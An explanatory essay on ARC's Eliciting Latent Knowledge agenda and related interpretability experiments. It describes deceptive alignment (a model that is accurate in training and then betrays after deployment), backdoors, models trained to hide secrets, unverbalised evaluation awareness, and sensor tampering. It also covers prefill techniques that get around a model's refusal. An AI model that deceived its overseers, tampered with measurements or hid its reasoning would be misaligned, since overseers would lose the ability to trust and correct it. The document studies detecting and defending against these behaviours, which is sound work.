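People can't judge from narrow answers whether a plan is good in the long run. They might need ideas they don't have yet, for example about whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers might be enough anyway, because people could leave such questions to their wiser future selves. Until then, the AI would only have to keep people safe and give them room to grow. It is normally clear whether someone is alive and healthy, and if it became unclear, something would already have gone wrong.

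They sketch a way to turn this into a goal for an AI, an approach known as *indirect normativity*:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. A person uses narrow questions to compare the people they might become over the next day, and chooses which one to trust with later decisions. If locking the door leads to a version who has eaten, and leaving it open leads to one who has missed a meal, they would probably choose the one who has eaten.
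2. That future person chooses whom to trust next. Since they exist only in a forecast, the AI predicts their choice.
3. The process repeats many times, and the AI takes the action that the last person in the chain likes best.

Small errors could add up along the chain. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 years would be about two in three. Christiano and colleagues think this risk is essentially unavoidable, because people already shape their future selves through everyday choices. They also don't expect an AI to predict the views of distant people in detail. It would only need to protect those people and acquire influence they could use later. An AI with its own goals would have to plan for a similar chain of successors, so Christiano and colleagues hope an equally capable AI could do the same for people.

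The plan assumes that people are fairly easy to keep safe while the AI does all this. It also misses what Christiano and colleagues call subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advert for you to watch, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You have been eating well and nobody has hurt you, so the answers to narrow questions about those years would reveal nothing wrong. People would treat the advert's effect on you as random, like Bob's 7. A more ambitious reporter might warn you about it, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that strategies like theirs could train one.

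One proposal is to detect this kind of influence without understanding how an advert works, by using the fact that such influence is rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose you could have seen any of 1,000 adverts and had no prior preference among them. If 999 of the resulting versions of you would dislike the paperclip plan and one would love it, the AI should be suspicious of the one that loves it, even if that is who you will actually become.

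But the AI would have to work out what an adversary could have done and didn't, which may require more than a solution to ELK. Averaging can also go wrong when normal conditions are rare among the possibilities. If people slowly went mad in most possible atmospheres, an average over atmospheres would favour the conclusions of mad people. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI override the average when it has an argument for doing so, for example that one atmosphere is closest to what people are adapted to. They wouldn't let it favour whatever would have happened by default, because a manipulator may have arranged the default. They call the scheme their best guess and say that making it precise would take much more work.

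### Why a reporter's answers are consistent

The method that produces an alarm instead of answers came from an idea in the original ELK report. A direct translator and a human simulator can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. The predictor's internal structure reflects this expectation, so the translator's answers do too. The simulator's answers fit the expectation because it searches for an explanation of the footage that a person would find consistent.

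Christiano and colleagues think of a reason as a way to verify that the answers are consistent. Developers could always check by running the whole system on many inputs, but that wouldn't distinguish the two reporters. Some predictors might allow a much shorter check. If one neuron represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another its presence at eleven, a large weight between them explains why the answers agree.

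Developers could then train a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and favour reasons that are simple or that depend on the predictor instead of the reporter. They could also treat the reason as evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the predictor's model and the human's model that refer to the same things. If *H* starts with a probability of one in a million, and a particular reason is ten million times as likely to turn up if *H* is true as for a random reporter, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of *H*. A human simulator's consistency would be much weaker evidence, because its search for consistent stories would already explain it.

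This was the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues, although they had no good definition of a reason.

### An alarm instead of an answer

Over the following year, ARC came to focus almost entirely on this approach. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which Christiano wrote about joint work with Mark Xu, applies it directly to the predictor. In the SmartVault, the procedure would go like this:

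1. Collect trusted cases in which the predictor forecasts footage of the diamond and the diamond really does stay in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce this forecast in those cases.
3. When a new plan leads to the same forecast, check whether π still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, reject the plan.

The developers don't need to find out what would happen to the diamond. They also don't need to train a reporter, so they can't end up with a human simulator instead of a translator.

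The forecast needs an explanation because it is so specific. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show consistent views of it, and it barely changes over time. The explanation has to be about the predictor's computation. Saying that training rewarded accurate forecasts wouldn't help, since that would be equally true if the diamond had been stolen and the picture faked.

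Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and π is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. The table shows how π applies to several cases.

| Case | Why the picture stays the same | Does π cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Light keeps arriving from the same stable arrangement of atoms | Yes |
| A robber feeds the camera a false picture | The picture no longer comes from light reflected by those atoms | No |
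| A robber swaps in a fake between two frames | The robber designed the fake to reflect light in the same way | No |
| A robber swaps in a copy that is exact to the last atom | A huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement | No |

In the last case, the atoms are in the same arrangement before and after the theft. Such an arrangement normally lasts because it withstands small disturbances, but that doesn't explain why it would survive a robbery. The test therefore gives the same result for the copied diamond as for the replaced chair.

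A real predictor would probably have many separate reasons for forecasting a diamond on camera. It might also give tampering a small probability in the trusted cases, even if none of them contains any. ARC therefore suggests choosing a number ε that is larger than the share of the forecasts that bad reasons could account for. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the forecasts in the trusted cases. A new case sets off the alarm if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. Here is an example with made-up shares:

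| Reason the diamond appears on camera | Share in trusted cases | Alarm if ε is 0.5%? | Alarm if ε is 0.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | No | No |
| A locked door keeps the robber out | 29.6% | No | No |
| A dog scares the robber away | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| The camera repeats old footage | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

When ε is 0.5%, the other reasons account for enough of the forecasts even without the dog, so the test can't rule out the dog as a form of tampering. A smaller ε removes this false alarm, but developers can use it only if they are confident that tampering is even rarer in the trusted cases. They could also ask the AI to choose plans that work for common reasons.

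### Explanations that fall short of proof

The alarm needs a precise definition of an explanation. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove, from the weights of a complicated predictor, that diamonds usually stay where they are. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, therefore study arguments that give a best guess and allow for later corrections. The arguments start from a default assumption about the average value, 𝔼, of a product:

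𝔼[*XY*] = 𝔼[*X*] 𝔼[*Y*]

This *presumption of independence* holds until someone finds a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related.

For example, an estimate of how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime depends on which relationships people have noticed so far. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime, so if the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime about once in 85 tries. But a prime *x* of this size is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. With all the known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%, to roughly one in 64. Assuming independence also gives one in 85 for *x* and *x* + 1, but one of those is always even, so the correct answer is zero.

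Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program, called a *heuristic estimator*, that takes any set of arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no result until someone finds a proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives a number and revises it when given a new argument.

Suppose the vault's camera shows the diamond on 90% of inputs, and a pressure plate under the pedestal detects its weight on 90%. If these were independent, both would happen on 81% of inputs. If the predictor instead forecasts both together on 90%, the extra nine percentage points need an explanation, such as the same diamond affecting both sensors. Running the predictor many times would show that the sensors agree but would not explain why.

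Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimates for two quantities should add up to its estimate for their sum, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its answer. They know of no estimator with all six, and their own attempt often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1. Even a perfect estimator's answers could get worse when it is given a valid argument, and someone who chose arguments to mislead it would usually succeed. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about this work, describes the hope that formalising such arguments would let researchers define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically. Without such a definition, developers can't say exactly when π covers a new case. ARC thinks another notion of explanation might also work, and mentions Redwood Research's causal scrubbing.

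### When the AI does something new

Harmless plans can also make the diamond appear on camera for an unusual reason. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a new way to stop a robber may look as suspicious as a new way to fake the footage. Vaniver, commenting on the forum version of the post, argued that in the typical important case, people want the AI to do something for unusual reasons.

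ARC considers this problem severe but replies that an AI could still use plans that nobody understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera in the normal way. It adds that flagging unfamiliar situations for people to check may be enough in some other uses of the method, such as catching a model that behaves well only during training. But an AI that protects a diamond has to deal with unfamiliar robbers.

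ARC's most important reply uses the pressure plate. When a new defence stops a robber, the diamond stays on its pedestal and affects both sensors, just as it does when nobody tries to steal it. When a robber fakes both readings, the sensors agree for a different reason. The developers would look for the part of π that explains as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new case. That part must still explain nearly all of their agreement in the trusted cases, and each sensor's individual reading in the new case.

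For the new defence, the developers have to keep the link between the diamond and the sensors' agreement, because the trusted cases depend on it. They also have to keep the link between the defence and the diamond, because otherwise they couldn't explain the new readings. These two links explain why the sensors agree, so there is no alarm. For the faked readings, the developers can explain each sensor by the robber's tampering but leave it out as an explanation for their agreement, since the trusted cases hardly need it. The agreement is then unexplained, so the alarm goes off.

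Two sensors might still miss a fake diamond of the right weight. The fake would affect both sensors as the real diamond does, so the explanation might cover it. ARC expects real situations to offer many more relationships than these two, but it put the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

### Finding the explanation

Even with a good definition of explanations, developers might be unable to find them. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this the natural candidate for the main technical risk. It gives reasons to expect progress on defining explanations and checking whether they apply, but no simple argument that finding them should be possible.

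David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises a related objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), part of a series that ARC recommends to readers interested in objections to its plans. A search for explanations has a limited computing budget, so it needs a way to prioritise parts of a model's behaviour. Matolcsi thinks that explaining anything interesting requires solving this "capacity allocation" problem, which seems extremely hard and which nobody knows how to solve. In the vault example, a search could use up its budget on how the predictor represents shadows and never reach the part that represents the robber.

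ARC replies that finding explanations is a relatively modest goal for interpretability, so failure would be a problem for interpretability in general. With a formal definition, it would also be a well-posed search problem, and ARC sees a plausible argument that the search is feasible. Developers could learn which features a model uses and work backwards from its output. ARC suspects that where this fails, gradient descent may also be unable to learn the direct translator, even from correct labels. No approach to ELK might work in such a case. These replies limit what the objection proves, but they don't provide a working search. (ARC's plans have also changed since Matolcsi wrote, according to its later post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.)

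### Tampering for the usual reason

Tampering could also work through the same mechanism that keeps the picture steady on an ordinary day. Suppose the camera repeats its last frame whenever it detects no movement. A robber who disables the motion detector can then take the diamond while the camera keeps showing the old frame. If the explanation for the steady picture includes only the repeated frames, it also applies to this theft. Detecting the theft requires an explanation that also includes why the frames repeat on an ordinary day, which is that nothing in the room is moving.

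It is less clear how far back to go when the AI has its own aims. ARC imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible. The model gives accurate forecasts during training to survive, then gives false ones after deployment to help start a robot rebellion. ARC hopes to tell the two periods apart because the forecasts vary for different reasons. During training, they vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy.

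But one explanation could cover both periods: the model always gives whatever forecast it expects to produce the most paperclips. A detector that accepted an explanation this broad would miss the betrayal, while one that required a much narrower explanation could raise the alarm whenever the model did anything new. Experiments haven't produced a dependable detector either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) found that some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested.

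A builder could look for signs of half-finished tampering. If a plan fakes two cameras and the developers remove half of its steps, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Removing half the steps from an honest defence might let the robber escape with the diamond, but both cameras would show that it was gone. The breaker can answer with a robber who tries to fake both cameras himself. Removing half the steps from an honest AI's plan to protect both cameras would then also make them disagree, so the test would flag the plan as tampering.

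## Tests on trained language models

The breaker's counterexamples can use imaginary predictors, but researchers have also trained reporters for real language models. Most of these experiments test a version of the baseline strategy, which trains the reporter on questions that people can answer.

*Activation Oracles* are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them on LatentQA, a 2024 method that researchers had previously tried only on narrow sets of questions. To use an oracle, someone runs the target model on some text, records its activations, and asks a question about them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation *v*, and after its second layer it adds *v* to its own activation *h* at that position:

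*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as *h*, so activations from different layers have a similar effect.

The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one processor, so the method easily meets ARC's requirement that honesty take little extra computation.

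The weakness is that a person could have answered almost all of the questions by reading the text. An oracle could do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as a reader would, which researchers call *text inversion*. This is the nearest equivalent here to human simulation, and the training does not rule it out.

### Models with planted secrets

One way to test for text inversion is to ask about something that the text doesn't contain. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it:

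- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The User Gender model gives advice suited to a man or a woman, but denies knowing which the user is.
- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that people can't read at a glance, but won't say what the instruction is.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The most effective was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model finish it. This technique and a similar one, in which the secret-keeping model writes the user's side of the conversation, let the auditor succeed over 90% of the time on gender and the coded instruction, but they worked less well on the Taboo word.

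Tools that examine the model's activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations. When they applied the same tools to the models before fine-tuning, the auditor gained little or nothing, so the signal came from what the models learned in fine-tuning.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on the same kinds of model. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations, and scored 59% on the coded instruction, compared with 52%. Its training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so these results are evidence that a reporter can generalise beyond its training questions. It also matched or beat the best technique that doesn't use activations on two of the three tasks.

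Having a model finish a sentence can reveal its secret if the model can already put that secret into words and has only learned not to. The predictor in the SmartVault may never have described a theft in words. These results are therefore better evidence about how to get around a refusal than about how to translate a predictor's knowledge into words.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

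Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to report the person's favourite food, sport and so on from the activations. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The answers weren't in the text, so the oracle was clearly getting some information from the activations. But the open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what they had learned.

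Other tests are worse at distinguishing a reporter that reads the activations from one that guesses from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on a common set of tests, a model given only the input text could match or beat methods that describe activations. A good score on those tests therefore doesn't show that a reporter has learned anything from the activations that it couldn't have learned from the text.

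Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the SmartVault problem. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. From the model's reasoning they took 54 neutral phrases that could appear in either case, such as "That means we only need to". They then gave an activation oracle the model's activations for the same phrase after a complete problem and after an incomplete one. The words were identical but the situations differed, just as the SmartVault footage can look the same whether or not the diamond is safe.

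The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and when the problem was complete, it still reported missing information 59% of the time. The activations may not have contained the answer at those points, so this doesn't prove that the oracle ignored information in them. But a reporter that relies on the text would likely produce the same result.

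In another experiment, they asked the oracle why a model was about to change its mind partway through a problem. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, or about 5% excluding those that could be worked out from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change its mind for a different reason, without changing the words the oracle read. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but whenever it did, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

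The oracle was also tested on knowledge that no experimenter had planted. The Chinese model Qwen3 has learned facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. The oracle could supply the facts that Qwen3 left out, but it was itself a copy of Qwen3 and had learned the same facts. An ordinary copy that received only the conversation did about as well. On some questions, the oracle gave more of the missing facts when it received no activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

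One result does favour reading a model's activations. When the researchers slightly altered the activations to make the model talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. A language model given only the text detected nothing unusual.

### Better oracles and new blind spots

Some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested whether an oracle could detect when a model was answering to please the user. The oracle tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.83. Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains the near-chance results in the earlier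 work. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues' best result on a similar task, 0.60, was already an AUC.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data. They cut a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the model's activations on the first part. This makes text inversion less useful, and the correct answer comes from what the model writes next rather than from a person's judgement. However, the method can only produce labels for things the model eventually puts into words. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

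The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. The filter removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it would keep mistakes that the oracle makes every time, which is the kind a human simulator would make.

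Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse on Taboo models when trained on the particular model being questioned. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle found the secret word in models that were trained only on the game and were willing to give hints.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close clue |
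|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still find the word in the activations of the oracles that failed to report it. The oracles may have failed because the word was in the background of every training example, so it never helped them choose between answers. Developers who retrain a reporter for each new predictor could create the same blind spot for anything that is always true of that predictor, including a hidden aim. Models that refused to give hints were harder for every oracle to read, and the effect was smaller for them.

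*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model instead of a separate oracle. The persona can use the model's latent state directly, which may make the model's knowledge easier to elicit. But developers still have to judge the persona's answers, which they can do only where they know the truth.

### Rewarding a reporter for rebuilding the activations

The largest group of winners in ARC's contest wanted to reward a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. Anthropic researchers have since built something very similar for a different purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The *verbalizer*, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the *reconstructor*, *R*, turns the text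 back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training doesn't require anyone to label the explanations as true or false, so the verbalizer can't learn human mistakes from such labels.

ARC objected to the contest entries because the reporter could hide a code in its answers. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by training both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. They checked for hidden codes by rewording the explanations, changing the order of their points, and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in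 the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers still think enough training would probably produce a code.

Rewording wouldn't reveal ARC's harder case, in which the reporter encodes the activations in the details of a believable but false story. The results show a mild version of this. The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text, such as naming a Korean historical source that the text never mentions. Deleting false claims related to the subject worsened the reconstructions more than deleting unrelated ones, though true claims mattered more than either and the pattern was noisy. Training can therefore reward a false statement for being roughly on the right subject. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

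The researchers used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They flagged a conversation if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 4% in a sample of ordinary coding conversations. Because the researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, they checked how the measurements changed when they made the prompts more realistic. Measured suspicion generally fell, as expected. This supports using the method to compare evaluations, but doesn't show whether any particular explanation is true.

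*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies the same question with a model made for the purpose. It asks an Activation Oracle whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", and averages over both orders of the two words because the oracle may be biased towards the later one.

### Quirky models and tampered measurements

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". They then tested the baseline strategy with a probe as a very simple reporter, training probes on easy questions and testing them on harder ones. The probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the model's answer was wrong.

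This result is encouraging because a probe that had learned to predict the model's answers would have repeated Bob's mistakes. But the truth was easy to read from the activations, and the same model had learned to state it whenever Alice's name appeared. ARC's counterexample involves a predictor for which translating honestly takes more work than simulating a person. A simple probe can't succeed on such a predictor, even with perfect labels.

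An early test of mechanistic anomaly detection used the same models. The detector had to identify when a model was answering as Bob, without labelled examples of his behaviour. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUC of 0.95 for a simple detector, and close to 0.99 where the model had learned Bob's rule well.

Later results were less favourable. EleutherAI developed detectors that estimate how parts of a network contribute to its output, but *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat simpler ones that use only the activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that detection on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, although Llama still followed Bob's rule. The detectors worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and Llama's were closer together, so the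 detectors were largely picking up that the two kinds of prompt produce different activations. A theft that works through the vault's normal mechanisms might not produce such a difference.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger and colleagues, describes a test closer to the SmartVault. Every measurement may indicate a good outcome, and a detector has to determine whether the outcome is real or something has tampered with the measurements. The researchers left training an AI that acts on the results to future work. A detector that does well on a fixed set of examples may still fail in the SmartVault, where the search for good-looking plans can find whatever kind of tampering the detector misses.

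### When the experimenters don't know the answer

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers need to know the secret to score the answers, and often to set up the method as well. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could find a model's planted motive when they read activations from just before its middle layer, but not when they read them two-thirds of the way through. Someone looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to read, and might conclude from the later one that the model had no hidden motive.

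Planting a secret can also make it unusually easy to detect. In an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the Taboo and User Gender models only on data about their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools that read them unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation largely fixed the problem, but each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning. They warn that secrets that arise during ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model and harder to find.

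The secrets are also things that people already have words for, such as "gold" or "female". A reporter can succeed without translating an unfamiliar concept, so even a perfect score would not weaken ARC's argument about ontology mismatch. A failure is hard to interpret because the reporter may be poorly trained. Worst-case analysis concerns what training would select in a predictor with concepts far from ours, and none of these models is known to have such concepts.

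The best test would use a model that knows something its evaluators don't learn until later. Wen and colleagues' experiment on the sex of blog writers partly meets this standard because human judges did badly, but the researchers had the correct answers from the start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a closer case, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In five such conversations, the verbalizer's explanations mentioned the language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from weak clues that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched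 the training data.

Nobody had planted this fact as a test, and the confirmation came after the guess. But the explanations only described how the model represented the user, and people worked out what was wrong with the data. The concepts were familiar, and the model had no apparent reason to hide them. One success is also weak evidence of how often such guesses are right. To measure that, researchers would have to record each guess before checking it and publish the wrong ones too.

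## Whether the worst case can be solved, and whether it is the right test

None of the strategies in the 2021 report worked in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues were optimistic. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand clearly why it was so difficult. They disagreed about the odds, with Christiano giving perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK can be solved and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change their picture of the problem.

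Researchers at the Alignment Research Center first thought the core problem was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. Several of their regularizers then seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, which left them unsure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones.

### How the forecasts turned out

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center had largely moved from training reporters to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. In another of the center's posts from late 2022, Christiano said he expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and checking whether they apply to a new case.

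That progress was slower than he expected. In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* said ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the original report. ARC still considered anomaly detection the most promising way to distinguish tampering from normal behaviour. ARC's later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* puts anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author, who doesn't speak for the whole organisation, can't begin to say how the method would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

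Christiano's 25% forecast is hard to score because ARC's view of the problem changed within a year, but the new approach hasn't produced a solution. His 50% forecast is still open, since ARC has neither a strategy that survives every counterexample nor a proof that no such strategy exists.

### When nobody can tell two causes apart

A reporter can warn of tampering only if some efficient computation distinguishes tampering from what normally happens. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano asks whether such a computation always exists when the two causes are clearly different. His best potential counterexample comes from prime numbers.

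The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. Pick a random number *a* smaller than *n*, and find the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For example, 15 fails when *a* is 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is a Carmichael number, meaning that it passes for every *a* even though it isn't prime. It passes because of a coincidence. Subtracting one from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560.

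Suppose people know only the Fermat test, and come up with the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass. They then ask an AI for a large number that passes and also has a second property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. They may well get a Carmichael number. In the SmartVault, footage of a diamond corresponds to passing the test, a diamond that is really there corresponds to a prime, and tampering corresponds to a Carmichael number.

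Mathematicians have better tests than the Fermat test. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. When divided by 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 but its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime. People had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found tests this reliable in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the weak test into a strong one automatically. Gradient descent might similarly find a predictor that relies on two different mechanisms but be unable to find anything that tells them apart.

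Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no counterexample, which would be a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. He didn't find the lack of a counterexample very reassuring, because the claim is so sweeping and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to search for one.

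If the claim is false, the problem also affects approaches other than anomaly detection. A loss function that rewards honest answers is useless if no efficient program can give them. Interpretability has the same difficulty, since understanding a predictor doesn't help if no efficient check can tell the two cases apart. Debate and amplification might remain safe but lose to competitors who use the opaque predictor.

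Such a case also tests ARC's definition of the problem. The predictor arguably doesn't know whether the diamond is safe, so its wrong answer might not count as a failure under the builder and breaker's rules. Christiano was reluctant to dismiss the case on those grounds, because "knowledge" is a vague word and people would be disempowered whether or not the AI knew it was disempowering them.

He considered several ways to prevent tampering that don't require telling every pair of mechanisms apart:

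- Developers could install so many well-tested sensors that fooling them would be harder than doing the task. Christiano found it frightening to depend on this, because the most capable AI systems would in a sense still want to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them.
- They could make the sensors just good enough that nobody fools them by accident. A system that proposed successful tampering would then have to be aiming at it, and developers might detect the aim in that system even if the predictor couldn't distinguish the outcomes.
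- They could try to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, design methods that work when it does, and keep checking that it does.

### Hiding a behaviour in a finished model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved theorems about a cleaner version of this question. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

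1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger changes, along with its answers to at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

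The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the attacker's functions are. This is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. If the dimension is a million, the backdoor has to affect far fewer than one input in a million. To detect the backdoor, the defender predicts the function's answer to the suspicious input from its answers to a sample of other inputs, repeats this with new samples, and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer.

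When the defender has limited computation, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently, as can some classes that can't be learned efficiently. For small decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests to the input, the defender needs no more time than it takes to run one tree, provided all inputs are equally likely. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include any reasonably fast program. The attacker can scramble the altered function so thoroughly that reading its description doesn't help the defender.

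The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoor to an AI that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, and notes that its results are useful only to the extent that the analogy holds. For ELK, the result about decision trees is encouraging because defending against a backdoor takes less work than learning the function again. The result about circuits is worrying, but it requires an attacker who deliberately scrambles the function. Training by gradient descent might not reward such scrambling, although some of the penalties proposed in the 2022 contest would have.

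The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) response is to give the defender more information. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to watch the whole training process and record new structure as it forms in the weights. Recovering everything a model has learned from the finished weights may be infeasible, but following the model as it learns might be feasible.

### A reason for every coincidence

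To work in the worst case, ARC's approach also needs there to be an explanation for every behaviour a model could have. ARC bases its belief that such explanations exist on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, someone should be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it.

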